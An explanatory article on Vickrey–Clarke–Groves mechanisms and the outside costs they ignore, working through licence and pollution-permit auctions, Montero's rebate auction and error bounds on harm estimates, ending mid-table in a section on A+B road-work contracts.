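# VCG mechanisms and the costs they leave to outsiders

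## How VCG mechanisms work and whose costs they leave out

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a procedure for making a joint decision when only the people involved know what each possible result is worth to them. Every participant reports a money value for each result. The organiser picks the result with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss they cause the others. Under these charges, nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Auctions are the most familiar use, but a town could also use a VCG mechanism to decide whether to build a bridge.

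VCG mechanisms are named after three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Tideman and Tullock (1976) write in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* that Vickrey described the underlying idea in 1961, in work on policy for a socialist economy. Clarke and Groves developed similar schemes in the early 1970s without knowing of each other's work or Vickrey's.

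The organiser maximises a total that includes only the participants' values. People who live beside a new factory or sit in traffic behind a building site usually don't take part, so their losses affect neither the decision nor the prices.

An outcome, *a*, is one complete way the decision might turn out, such as "firm A gets the licence". A participant's valuation is the money value it puts on each possible outcome, and its payoff is its value for the chosen outcome minus whatever it pays. Declared welfare is the sum of the valuations that participants report. An outsider is anyone affected by the outcome whose gain or loss is not included in that sum. The outside cost, D(a), is the total loss that outcome *a* causes outsiders. Total welfare is the sum of participants' true valuations minus the outside cost. Payments cancel out because whatever one person pays, another receives.

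### The second-price auction

The simplest VCG mechanism sells a single item. To explain it, Nisan begins with two rules that fail in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. If the seller gives the item free to whoever reports the highest value, everyone exaggerates. If the winner instead pays its own bid, a bidder who reports its real value gains nothing by winning. It therefore bids less, and how much less it should bid depends on guesses about its rivals.

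Vickrey's solution was to sell the item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom give the example of a winner who bids 10 and pays 8, the highest losing bid. If the item is worth 10 to that bidder, any bid above 8 wins it for 8, a gain of 2, while any bid below 8 loses the item and the gain. If the highest rival bid were 12, the bidder could win only by bidding more than 12, and would then pay 12 for something worth 10. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can do no better than to bid its real value. Economists call a mechanism truthful when participants can do no better than to report their real values, whatever the others report.

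### The general rule and why it is truthful

The general mechanism works for any set of outcomes. Let V(a) be the sum of all participants' declared values for outcome *a*, and let V₋ᵢ(a) be the same sum without participant *i*.

- It chooses the outcome *a* at which V(a) is highest.
- It charges each participant *i* the amount pᵢ = M₋ᵢ − V₋ᵢ(a), where M₋ᵢ is the highest total the other participants could have reached if *i* had not been there.

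The mechanism charges *i* the difference between the total value the others could have had without *i* and the total value they get with *i* present. In the sale of a single item, the others could have had the second-highest value without the winner, but they get nothing with the winner present. The winner therefore pays the second-highest bid, so the general rule reproduces Vickrey's auction.

The proof of truthfulness takes a few lines. Participant *i*'s payoff is its true value for the chosen outcome minus the charge:

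vᵢ(a) − pᵢ = vᵢ(a) + V₋ᵢ(a) − M₋ᵢ

The last term depends only on what the others report, so *i* cannot change it. So *i* wants the outcome that maximises its own true value plus the others' declared values. The organiser maximises the same sum, but with *i*'s declared value in place of its true one. If *i* reports truthfully, the two sums are identical and the organiser picks the outcome that *i* would have picked. A false report can at best lead to an outcome that is just as good for *i*. This holds even if the others misreport their values.

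Tideman and Tullock illustrate the rule with three voters choosing between two options. Voter 1 would pay $30 to have the first option and voter 3 would pay $40, while voter 2 would pay $60 to have the second. The first option wins by $70 to $60. Without voter 1, the second option would have won by $60 to $40, so voter 1's participation costs the other two a net $20, which voter 1 must pay. By the same reasoning, voter 3 pays $30. Voter 2 did not change the result and pays nothing, but also receives no compensation for losing an option they would have paid $60 to have.

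A designer has little freedom over these charges. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version of Bengt Holmström's theorem that, when the range of possible valuations is wide enough, VCG is the only mechanism with direct reports in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy, the outcome always maximises the participants' total value, and losers neither pay nor receive money. A seller who thinks the price too low for a polluting bidder therefore cannot raise it without giving up one of these properties.

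### What "each pays its externality" covers

Textbooks often summarize the payment rule as each participant paying its externality. An externality is an effect on someone that the person causing it neither pays for nor is paid for, and Nisan writes that the charges "make each player internalize the externalities that he causes". Brown University's lecture notes *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) define the payment more exactly, as the externality that a bidder imposes "on all the other bidders, collectively". The formula therefore leaves out harm to anyone who is not a bidder, such as harm from pollution.

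The charge does capture a kind of crowding. *Generalized Vickrey Auctions* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1994) describes the second price as a congestion price, because the bidder who gets the good crowds out the next bidder. The social cost of this is the benefit the displaced bidder forgoes. That is the whole social cost if nobody else is affected.

The charge can even be zero. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a government sells two spectrum licences, which are rights to use certain radio frequencies. One bidder wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it. Two others would each pay $2 billion for a single licence, and they win one each. If either winner were removed, the remaining bidders could reach a total value of $2 billion, which is what the other winner gets anyway. Neither winner reduces the value available to the other bidders, so both pay nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom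 present this as a weakness in revenue, and it is a serious one for a seller. The price also leaves out harm to people outside the auction, so the winners would still pay nothing if their transmitters ruined television reception for a whole city.

The people whose loss the payment measures do not receive it. In a second-price auction, the winner pays what the item was worth to the runner-up, but the seller keeps the money. Tideman and Tullock explain that this is deliberate. Participants who expected a share of the revenue would adjust their reports to increase it, so the organiser must waste the money or give it to people who do not vote. They also rule out compensating losers, because a voter who expected to lose and be compensated would claim a larger loss.

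Outsiders do not bid, so the organiser could give them the proceeds without changing anyone's bid, provided they could not influence the amount by making claims of their own. The money would help them, but the organiser would still have chosen the outcome without considering their losses, and the amount available would not depend on how much they were harmed.

### Missing people and missing bids

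Two different things can keep a harm out of declared welfare, and they call for different repairs.

The sum may leave out the people who suffer the harm. They do not bid, perhaps because nobody invited them, there are too many of them with too little at stake each, or they are not yet born. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advertising auctions, in which platforms sell the attention of users who place no bids. The paper separates a bidder's private value, which includes any altruism the bidder feels, from the effects the bidder has not taken into account. This avoids double counting. If a firm already bids less because it dislikes poisoning a river, only the damage it ignores belongs in the outside cost. Outside effects can also be good, in which case D(a) is negative and the auction may pass over a bidder whose success would have benefited many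 others.

In other cases the people who suffer are bidding, but the rules give them no way to report the harm. The bidding language, which is the set of valuations a participant can express, usually covers only the goods that participant receives. *Combinatorial Auctions with Externalities* (Krysta, Michalak and colleagues, 2010) calls the assumption that bidders care only about their own goods arguably rather unrealistic. A telecoms company, for example, also loses if a competitor wins licences for neighbouring areas. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a bidder values one of two goods at 10 if its rival wins nothing, but at 4 if the rival wins the other good. An ordinary bid can't express both values because it allows only one number for the good. The paper proposes a language in which a bid attaches values to logical conditions on the whole allocation, such as "I get this good and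 my rival does not get that one".

With bids of that scope, VCG handles harm among participants well. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to firm A and 80 to firm B, and that B would lose 30 on its existing business if A won. B reports 80 for the outcome in which it wins and −30 for the outcome in which A wins. Declared welfare is then 70 if A wins and 80 if B does, so B gets the licence. If the licence were worth 120 to A, A would win and pay 110, which is the 80 that B could have had from the licence plus the 30 that B would lose. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) confirms that VCG maximises the participants' welfare even when they care who else gets what, so long as each knows its own valuation without needing the others' information.

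Real auctions often do not let bidders bid on entire allocations. Kasberger (2023), in *When Can Auctions Maximize Post-Auction Welfare?*, notes that some spectrum auctions have ended with a round that is basically VCG, but with bids on the bidder's own share of the licences. He reserves the term "true" VCG for bids on entire allocations. Limiting bids in this way can destroy truthfulness as well as lose information. In a plain second-price auction, for example, firm B would not know whether to bid 80 or 110, since the answer depends on who would win in its place.

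A richer bidding language does nothing for the people who never bid. Their case needs an example of its own.

### A licence with three bidders

A government is selling one licence to operate a plant. The licence is worth 100 to firm A, 80 to firm B and 50 to firm C, and a firm that does not win does not care which rival does. Local residents, who do not bid, would lose 60 if A ran the plant, 10 if B did and nothing if C did.

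| Who gets the licence | Value to the winner | Outside cost | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wins and pays 80. A gains 20, the government receives 80 and the residents lose 60, so total welfare is 40. Giving the licence to B would have produced 70, and even C, the lowest bidder, would have been a better choice than A. A wins even though all three firms bid their real values and the organiser correctly maximised declared welfare, which is 20 higher with A than with B.

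The size of the loss follows from the definitions. Let *a* be the outcome the mechanism chooses and *b* the outcome with the highest total welfare. The welfare loss is the total welfare of *b* minus that of *a*. Rearranged, this becomes:

Loss = [D(a) − D(b)] − [V(a) − V(b)]

The first bracket is the extra harm the chosen outcome does to outsiders, and the second is the extra value the bidders get from it. In the example, the extra harm is 60 − 10 = 50 and the extra value is 100 − 80 = 20, so the loss is 30.

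The second bracket is never negative, because the mechanism always picks the outcome that the bidders value most. The loss therefore cannot exceed the extra harm. If a regulation kept every outcome's cost to outsiders between zero and a fixed ceiling, the loss could not exceed that ceiling. The loss is zero when the chosen outcome's lead in value to the bidders is at least as large as its extra harm, compared with every alternative, including selling nothing.

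Whether the auction produces the right outcome therefore depends largely on whether high bidders also do the most harm. If the outside costs were swapped, so that A harmed nobody and C caused the loss of 60, the auction would produce the right outcome even though nobody had measured the harm. There is some reason to expect high bidders to do the most harm when harm is a by-product of saving money, because a firm that skips the filters has lower costs and can afford to bid more.

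If the harm to outsiders has no upper limit, the loss has none either. Suppose the outside cost of A's plant rises from 60 to 600. The bids don't change, so A still wins and pays 80, but total welfare falls to −500 and the loss grows to 570. Parker and colleagues make the same point with a single-item VCG auction, where the winner's private value plus its outside effect can be arbitrarily negative. This doesn't show how bad a typical auction is, but it does mean that the mechanism alone cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the available welfare.

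The welfare loss differs from the harm that outsiders bear. If the outside cost of A's plant is again 60 and the licence is worth 140 to A, total welfare is 80 with A and 70 with B, so A should win, and does. The welfare loss is zero, but the residents are still worse off by 60. The economics blog Knowledge Problem quotes James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine as writing that "externalities, external effects, may remain even in full Pareto equilibrium", a position where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

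Compensation offsets the harm to the residents but does not reduce the loss. In the original example, the government could fully compensate the residents by paying them 60 of the 80 it received. A would still hold the licence, though, and the 30 that B's plant would have added would still be lost. Whether the residents should be paid when A is the right winner is a question of fairness, which the formula for the loss does not cover.

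### Whether the objective is to blame

A defender of VCG can reply that the mechanism maximises whatever total the designer specifies, so leaving out the residents is the designer's mistake, not a flaw in the mechanism.

The reply is logically right. Nisan's treatment of public projects already goes beyond the participants' own values. A government considers building a bridge at a commonly known cost C, and should build it only if the citizens' values add up to more than C. To fit this into the VCG rule, Nisan adds a player called "government", whose only possible valuation is a loss of C if the bridge is built. An outside cost could be added in the same way. Jehiel and Moldovanu report a more general result by Kevin Roberts. If there are at least three outcomes and participants may have any valuations, then every deterministic choice rule that can be made truthful maximises a weighted sum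 of the participants' values plus a fixed amount for each outcome. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest treating the fixed amounts as the designer's own preferences. Minus D(a) is such an amount if it does not depend on the bids, and a cost term of this kind can repair the licence example, as the case of pollution licences will show. Parker and colleagues likewise accept that VCG can maximise total welfare when all affected parties report their values.

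Nothing in the VCG idea compels anyone to ignore outsiders, but people using the mechanism may still overlook them. Auction theorists call an outcome efficient when it maximises the welfare of the bidders, and Kasberger uses a separate phrase, "truly (socially) efficient", for outcomes that also take account of the consumers who later buy from the bidders. A minister who hears that an auction is efficient may well take the word in the wider sense. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that governments selling mobile licences in Europe cared about consumers as well as about the sale. Hitzig's *The normative gap* (2019), a study of how economists redesigned the assignment of pupils to Boston's public schools, argues that the objectives built into an economic design can differ from policymakers' goals, and that the design may then make it harder for those affected to object. Auctions seem open to the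 same problem. Once the brief describes an auction as "efficient", the residents' complaint looks like a plea for special treatment, even though it identifies costs that the welfare calculation left out.

The reply also assumes that the designer knows what cost to include for outsiders. Everybody knows the cost of Nisan's bridge, but VCG exists because valuations are private, and it elicits them by making people's payments depend on what they report. The designer could include outsiders on the same terms, but they might object. Suppose the bridge costs 100, the other citizens value it at 130 in total, and one resident would suffer a loss of 50. The total value is then 80, so the resident's report stops the bridge from being built. Under Nisan's formula the resident pays 30, the net gain that the others have forgone. The rule gives the resident no reason to lie, but it charges the resident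 for avoiding harm. If the designer drops that charge and asks outsiders what they stand to lose, they have an incentive to exaggerate. If the designer asks nobody, someone else has to estimate D(a), and the VCG payments give that person no incentive to get it right.

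## Pollution licences: adding a measured harm to the objective

If the organiser has an estimate of what each outcome would cost outsiders, it can subtract that estimate from declared welfare before choosing. Much of the research on this approach concerns pollution, where a regulator can often estimate the damage but does not know what it would cost each firm to emit less. A VCG mechanism can get the firms to reveal those costs, provided that someone supplies the damage estimate.

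### The cost term

The organiser fixes the outside cost D(a) of every outcome before anyone bids, and then chooses the outcome at which V(a) − D(a) is highest. The subtracted amount is the cost term. Each participant *i* pays

pᵢ = M₋ᵢ − [V₋ᵢ(a) − D(a)]

where M₋ᵢ is now the highest value of V₋ᵢ − D that the organiser could have reached without *i*. Participant *i*'s payoff is therefore

vᵢ(a) + V₋ᵢ(a) − D(a) − M₋ᵢ

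The earlier proof of truthfulness still holds because *i* cannot influence the last term and the organiser maximises the rest as reported. The proof requires only that nobody's report can change the harm figure attached to any outcome. A bid may change which outcome wins, and so which figure applies, but not the figures themselves. If the organiser revised the figures after reading the bids, a firm might gain by bidding in a way that made its plant look cleaner.

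In the licence example, subtracting the residents' losses of 60, 10 and 0 from the bids of 100, 80 and 50 leaves scores of 40 for A, 70 for B and 50 for C, so B wins. B pays 60, made up of 50 for displacing C, which would have won without B, and 10 for the residents' loss. Total welfare is 70, compared with 40 in the uncorrected auction. To win, A would have had to bid more than 130, which is the sum of B's score of 70 and the residents' loss of 60 from A's plant.

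Under Holmström's theorem, a seller could not raise the price to a polluting bidder without giving up one of VCG's usual properties. The organiser has now given up maximising the bidders' own total value, which is 80 with B and would have been 100 with A.

### What Roberts' theorem requires

An affine maximiser is a rule that chooses the outcome with the highest value of

Σ λᵢvᵢ(a) − κ(a)

where each weight λᵢ is zero or more, at least one is positive, and κ(a) is a fixed amount for each outcome. VCG with a cost term is the case in which every weight is 1 and κ(a) = D(a). Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, suggest that the fixed amounts can stand for "societal values, such as externalities or the welfare of future generations".

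By Roberts' theorem, every truthful rule is an affine maximiser under certain conditions. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) sets these out in full. Each participant knows its own valuation and cares about money in the additive way assumed here. There are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and each one wins under some combination of reports. A participant may attach any value to any outcome. Under these conditions, a designer who wants honest reports must include outside harm as a fixed amount per outcome.

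The last condition is demanding, and the licence example does not meet it, because each firm cares only about whether it wins. Other truthful rules are therefore possible. The government could offer the licence to A at 130, then to B at 60 if A declined, and then to C for nothing. No firm's answer affects the price it faces, so none has a reason to lie, yet no choice of weights and fixed amounts reproduces this rule for all possible valuations. The theorem can also fail when the size of valuations is limited. Mishra and Sen give an example with two participants, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. Their rule is truthful, yet it selects *c* even when the first participant prefers *c* to *b* by 0.6 and the second prefers *b* to *c* by 0.9.

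Mishra and Sen recover a similar result for limited valuations by requiring the rule to treat all outcomes alike, as a city planner might if they had no preference between an opera house, a school and a park. Their result does not help here, because a planner who subtracts pollution costs deliberately treats outcomes differently. Carbajal and colleagues extend the theorem more usefully, to cases with infinitely many outcomes, such as a quantity of pollution that can take any value. They also correct the theorem's converse, because an affine maximiser that gives somebody zero weight may not be truthful. In their example, the rule follows participant 1's wishes and breaks ties by choosing whatever participant 2 likes least, which gives participant 2 a reason to lie.

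### Asking firms what it costs to pollute less

Before the United States began trading licences for sulphur dioxide, the Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters about the cost of cutting emissions. According to *Tell the Truth or Not?* (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019), the firms overstated or overestimated their costs, so the agency set the cap much too high. Firms that expect to pay for their emissions are tempted to understate their costs instead, because a regulator who thinks cleaning up is cheap will allow less pollution and, when each further unit does more harm than the last, charge a lower price for it.

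The schemes below all use the same example. An industry emitting *x* units would pay 100 − *x* to emit one more. The marginal damage, the harm from one more unit, is *x*, so total damage is *x*²/2. Without regulation, the industry emits 100 units, where one more is worth nothing to it. Those emissions are worth 5,000 to the industry and do 5,000 of damage, so total welfare is 0. Total welfare is highest at 50 units, where the value of one more equals its harm. Emissions are then worth 3,750 and do 1,250 of damage, so total welfare is 2,500. A regulator who knows the damage but not what the industry would pay cannot work out that 50 is the best level.

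Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, solved this problem with a tax based on VCG. Each firm reports its costs of reducing emissions, and the regulator calculates the best emission levels, x*, as if all the reports were true. Firm *i* then pays

Tᵢ = D(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cⱼ(x*ⱼ) + Aᵢ

The first term is the damage from firm *i*'s actual emissions together with the levels assigned to the other firms. The second is the other firms' reported clean-up costs, and Aᵢ is an amount that does not depend on firm *i*'s report. The firm also bears its own clean-up costs, so its total bill equals the social cost plus a constant, and it minimises that bill by reporting honestly and emitting the assigned amount. Setting Aᵢ to minus the lowest social cost achievable without firm *i* gives the VCG payment.

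The tax works even if one firm's pollutant is more harmful than another's. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that a regulator that cannot collect reports, but knows how costs are distributed across firms, can put expected values into the formula instead. Each firm then sets its emissions without allowing for the others' actual costs, so some welfare is generally lost. In a large industry with similar firms, the loss becomes negligible because the actual mix of costs will be close to the expected one.

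Evan Kwerel had proposed a simpler scheme in 1977. The regulator issues tradable licences and promises a subsidy for every licence a firm holds beyond its emissions, setting both the number of licences and the subsidy from the firms' reports. In the example, honest reports lead to 50 licences and a subsidy of 50. If the firms exaggerate and report a demand of 140 − x, the regulator issues 70 licences and offers a subsidy of 70, so the firms cut emissions to 30 and hand back 40 licences. When firms buy all their licences at the market price, this exaggeration raises their total cost from 3,750 to 4,550, and honesty is each firm's best choice as long as the others are honest too.

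If they received the licences free, however, the same lie would turn a cost of 1,250 into a profit of 350, because they would receive 2,800 in subsidies and spend 2,450 on clean-up. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, proves that firms with free licences would exaggerate as far as the rules allowed. Auctioning the licences does not reliably solve the problem, because firms can bid low to keep the price down. Dasgupta and colleagues add that the scheme needs a competitive licence market and becomes cumbersome if pollutants differ in harmfulness. *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control* shows that firms also stop reporting truthfully when citizens buy licences to reduce pollution, and that a version with a minimum price restores truthful reporting.

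### Montero's auction, step by step

Montero wanted a scheme closer to the licence markets that regulators already ran. He wrote that the earlier schemes that reached the best outcome, except Kwerel's, were so complicated that he saw nothing like them in use or even under consideration. His own design, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008, is a sealed-bid auction with a rebate.

1. Each firm submits a demand schedule, which states how many licences it would buy at every price.
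2. The regulator uses marginal damage as its supply curve. It does not fix the number of licences in advance, but issues them up to the point where one more unit of pollution would do more harm than the firms would pay for it.
3. For each firm, the regulator subtracts the other firms' demand from this supply at every price. The remainder is the supply open to that firm, and its curve gives the firm's residual marginal damage. The area under the curve up to lᵢ licences is the residual damage, Dᵢ(lᵢ).
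4. The firm receives the number of licences at which its own demand meets this remaining supply, and pays the price *p* at that point for each. The price comes out the same for every firm.
5. The regulator then returns a fraction of the firm's payment, αᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ(lᵢ)/(p·lᵢ).

After the rebate, the firm has paid Dᵢ(lᵢ). If there is only one firm, there is no other demand to subtract, so the residual damage equals the pollution damage. In the running example, demand meets marginal damage at 50 licences and a price of 50. The firm pays 2,500 and the damage is 1,250, so the regulator returns half the revenue. The emissions are worth 3,750 to the firm and its net payment is 1,250, so its payoff is 2,500, which equals total welfare.

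The size of the rebate matters because a firm that buys many licences can lower their price by understating its demand. The table shows the result if the single firm submits the report that benefits it most.

| Revenue returned | Licences issued | Price | Firm's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,667 | 2,222 |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |

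The firm understates its demand and emits too little if it gets no rebate, but with a full rebate it exaggerates its demand until it can pollute as freely as before. A rebate of half makes its payoff rise and fall with total welfare, so it has no reason to misreport its demand. The firm doesn't need to know the damage function, as long as it trusts the regulator to apply one fixed in advance.

If the industry is instead split into two identical firms, they still get 50 licences in total at a price of 50, and each pays 1,250 before the rebate. Without the first firm, the second would have 33.3 licences instead of 25, so the first firm's presence reduces the second's value by 347. It also raises the pollution damage by 694, from 556 to 1,250. The sum, 1,042 after rounding, is the first firm's residual damage. The regulator returns the remaining sixth of its payment, 208. Like B's price of 60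 in the licence example, the resulting charge has one part for displacing a rival and one for harming outsiders.

In Montero's symmetric example, in which the industry's demand and the marginal damage have equally steep slopes, the rebate for *n* firms is 1/(4n − 2). That is 10% for three firms, 2.6% for ten and less than 0.3% for a hundred. In a large industry no single firm can change the price much, so it gains little by understating its demand, and a small rebate is enough for it to report honestly. The auction then resembles a Pigouvian tax, which charges firms the marginal damage of each unit of pollution. If marginal damage is constant, the regulator returns nothing even when there is only one firm, because the firm cannot affect the price.

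### A trial with students

Requate and colleagues tested the auction on 623 undergraduates in Malaysia. Each student played a firm, alone or in an industry of two or three, and privately knew how much the firm would emit without regulation. The student reported a figure for this amount to the regulator, which then set the number of licences and their price. In some groups the licences were free, in others the firms paid in full, and in the rest they received Montero's rebate. After three practice rounds, the students played twenty rounds that could count towards their earnings. The researchers mainly analysed the last ten.

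Students given free licences overstated their emissions, while those who paid in full understated them. The overstatement was in line with a theory in which the best report was two to four times the true figure. Under the rebate, reports stayed close to the truth whatever the size of the industry. But the rebate did better than full payment only when there was a single firm, because with two or three firms the full-price sale was already almost perfectly efficient.

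This is good evidence that people can learn to report honestly under the rebate, at least with practice and an on-screen profit calculator. The task was easier than the one real firms would face under Montero's scheme, because the students reported one number instead of a whole demand schedule. The experimenters also supplied the damage function, so the trial did not test whether anyone could measure the harm.

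The result makes the rebate seem unnecessary in all but the smallest markets. Carbon auctions commonly omit the rest of the design too. According to *Reducing Inefficiency in Carbon Auctions with Imperfect Competition* (2019), the agency offers a fixed number of licences, ignores bids below a reserve price and charges all winners the same amount per licence. Such auctions are not truthful. Montero does, however, point to the American sulphur dioxide auctions as a precedent for returning revenue to polluters. Later papers apply his idea to other kinds of harm, including farm use of antimicrobials in *A Montero Auction Mechanism to Regulate Antimicrobial Consumption in Agriculture* (2020).

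### Revenue, cartels and fixed caps

The payments do not balance. With one firm in the example, the regulator keeps 1,250, which would exactly compensate the people harmed. With two firms it keeps 2,083, although the damage is still 1,250. It can't simply hand the surplus back to the firms, because a firm that could increase its refund by changing its bid would do so.

Montero offers an approximate solution. The regulator calculates what each of the other firms would have paid if firm *i* had not taken part, and refunds the average to firm *i*, which cannot influence that figure. With three symmetric firms and linear curves, the refunds add up to between 60% and 150% of the revenue. With ten firms, the range narrows to between 90% and 111%. A regulator that must not run a deficit could scale the refunds down and keep the difference.

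Rebates may also have a cost if the government could have used the money to reduce a damaging tax. Montero's formula then gives a smaller rebate, even though this leads to too little pollution. If each unit of money returned costs the public an extra 0.25 in this way, the single firm in the example gets back 40% of its payment instead of half, and receives about 45 licences instead of 50.

In Montero's analysis, collusion reduces the regulator's revenue but leaves pollution at the best level. The two firms in the example could agree that one will bid for both while the other submits nothing. The regulator would then treat them as a single firm and return half of what they paid. It would still issue 50 licences, but it would keep 1,250 instead of 2,083. Montero proves that this kind of agreement is the most profitable for any cartel. Under the tax of Dasgupta and colleagues, with its constant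 set to give VCG payments, a cartel would gain by exaggerating its members' demand, and pollution would rise above the best level.

The reassuring result depends on the cartel finding its best plan, which requires members to tell one another their true demand and share out the licences and savings afterwards. If they just agreed to bid low, the auction would issue too few licences. Montero thinks such a pact would be hard to enforce, since a member who doesn't know the others' true demand can't tell whether they have kept to it. In the student trial, reports under both paid schemes differed from the levels best for a cartel.

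If the law has already set the number of licences, the auction can still allocate them to the firms that value them most, but it cannot correct the number. With a cap of 80 in the running example, even a perfect auction yields total welfare of only 1,600, which is 900 below the best level.

Montero also argues that the tax of Dasgupta and colleagues fails under a fixed cap. Each firm could claim that it has no clean-up costs as long as it gets an equal share of the cap, then emit that share and pay nothing. No firm would gain by behaving differently. This is a weakness, but the tax is still truthful, because an honest report remains a best choice for every firm. Montero's own auction has a similar bad equilibrium. If every firm bids for its equal share at any price, the supply left for each firm equals that share, its residual damage is zero, and the regulator refunds its entire payment.

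### When the estimate of harm is wrong

Suppose the regulator does not know D(a) and instead uses an estimate, D̂(a), which is wrong by at most *e* for every outcome. The bidders still have no reason to lie, because the proof of truthfulness does not assume that the estimate is accurate. The outcome may be worse, but total welfare falls by at most 2*e*.

To prove this, let *a* be the outcome the regulator chooses with its estimate, and *b* the outcome with the highest total welfare.

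- Since the estimate for *a* is off by at most *e*, V(a) − D(a) ≥ V(a) − D̂(a) − e.
- Since the regulator preferred *a* to *b*, V(a) − D̂(a) ≥ V(b) − D̂(b).
- Since the estimate for *b* is off by at most *e*, V(b) − D̂(b) ≥ V(b) − D(b) − e.

Together these give V(a) − D(a) ≥ V(b) − D(b) − 2e.

The factor of two arises because the regulator can underestimate the harm from one outcome and overestimate the harm from another. In the licence example, suppose it estimates the harm from A's plant at 44 instead of 60 and the harm from B's at 26 instead of 10, an error of 16 in each case. A's score is then 56 and B's is 54, so A wins and total welfare falls from 70 to 40. The loss of 30 is just under the limit of 32.

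Equal errors on both plants would not have changed their order, but could still have stopped the sale, because selling to nobody causes zero harm by definition. If the regulator overstated each of the three plants' harm by 71, every score would be negative and the regulator would keep the licence, losing the whole 70.

Ordinary VCG leaves out the harm to outsiders, which amounts to estimating it at zero. The error is then as large as the greatest harm, and the 2e limit grows with it. Parker and colleagues put no limit on the harm, so they could make the loss from ordinary VCG as large as they liked. A rough estimate can therefore be much better than none, provided its error is bounded.

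The limit covers the worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller. The regulator in the running example would issue 33.3 licences if it thought marginal damage was twice its true level, and 66.7 if it thought marginal damage was half that level. Either mistake loses 278 out of a possible 2,500, or about 11%. Yet the doubled estimate overstates the damage from 100 units by 5,000, so the 2e limit is 10,000, which is too large to be useful.

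The truthfulness guarantee covers only the bids. In the licence example, A would gain 30 if it could persuade the government before the auction that its plant was harmless, because it would then win and pay 70. B, which already wins, could save up to 10 by making C's plant look more harmful, because B's price depends on the highest losing score, which could fall from C's 50 to A's 40. Firms therefore have a reason to influence the harm estimates, and the payment rule does nothing to keep them honest when they do. A regulator can protect itself by measuring harm independently when the harm is physical and visible, but some harms, such as those to neighbours of a waste plant, are known only to the people who suffer them.

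### Learning the harm from one sale to the next

A government that sells licences repeatedly may be able to correct its estimates as it goes. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, study a government that sells pollution licences by VCG and observes the harm only after each sale. The government sets a reserve price for each firm, the least that firm must pay for a licence, and adjusts these prices from round to round.

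Honest bidding is a firm's best choice in any single sale, but it may not be across the series. A firm that expects to return could bid low now to bring down its future reserve price. Huh and Kandasamy discourage this in two ways. The government chooses its reserve prices partly at random, gradually favouring those that would have done well in the past, so that one false bid has little effect on later prices. In a small share of rounds, it also ignores the reserve prices and offers permits to all the firms at one random price. A firm that misreported its value may then miss a permit it wanted or buy one at a loss. With these changes, honest bidding is each firm's best choice if the other firms are honest, a weaker guarantee than VCG gives in a single sale.

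Huh and Kandasamy measure success by regret, the gap between the government's result and the result it would have got from the best fixed set of reserve prices, chosen with hindsight. If firms look ahead over roughly *T*ʰ of the *T* rounds, total regret grows no faster than *T*^((1 + *h*)/2), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whenever *h* is below 1. If firms care about the whole future as much as the present, *h* is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees this. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. They also study a related problem in which a seller posts prices to a single returning buyer, who values the good between 0 and 1 and does not discount the future. They prove that any scheme that keeps this buyer honest can lose at least a quarter of a unit of revenue per round.

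Low regret also does not guarantee that total welfare is close to its maximum, because the best fixed reserve prices may be a poor substitute for a cost term. They work well in this model if each firm does a steady amount of harm, since the government can sell to as many firms as it likes and only has to turn away those whose permits are worth less than the harm. Reserve prices set equal to the harms can fail when there is only one licence. In the licence example, these prices would be 60, 10 and 0, and A would still win by bidding 100, at a price of 80. The government would have to set A's reserve price above 100 to keep it out, and the right figure would change with B's value from one sale to the next.

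## Road works: charging contractors for drivers' lost time

A highway department usually awards a road repair to the qualified contractor that bids the lowest price. The drivers delayed by the works do not bid, and their small individual losses add up. If a driver's time is worth $12 an hour, a three-minute delay costs 60 cents, and 100,000 such delays a day cost $60,000.

On a busy road the loss can be far larger. *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Bajari and Lewis, 2009) gives the example of US 101, which carries more than 175,000 commuters a day through Silicon Valley. If road works delayed each of them by half an hour in each direction, and their time was worth $10 an hour, they would lose $1.75 million a day. Contractors in California paid at most $40,000 for each day they finished late, and nothing for the days before a fairly generous deadline.

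A deadline works like a fixed cap on pollution. The agency's engineer sets it without knowing what faster work would cost each firm, and a firm that could cheaply finish a month early gains nothing by doing so. Several American states therefore put a price on each day of work and count it when they compare bids. These auctions routinely use this cost term, but they are not VCG mechanisms.

### Price plus days

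In an A+B auction, each firm bids a price, A, and a number of working days. The agency multiplies the days by a daily delay cost to get B, and the firm with the lowest A + B wins. The agency pays the winner only A, and the days it bid become its deadline. The contractor pays a penalty for each day it finishes late, and some contracts also give it a bonus for each day it finishes early.

California's transportation department, Caltrans, still awards contracts this way. Its *Bid Download Report By Bid Amount* (2025) lists a firm that bid $1,043,788.70 and 60 days. At $4,200 a day, the time added $252,000 to its score.

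Suppose the delay cost is $20,000 a day and two firms bid for a larger job.

| Firm | Price | Days | Delay cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower firm | $10.0 million | 100 | $2.0 million | $12.0 million |
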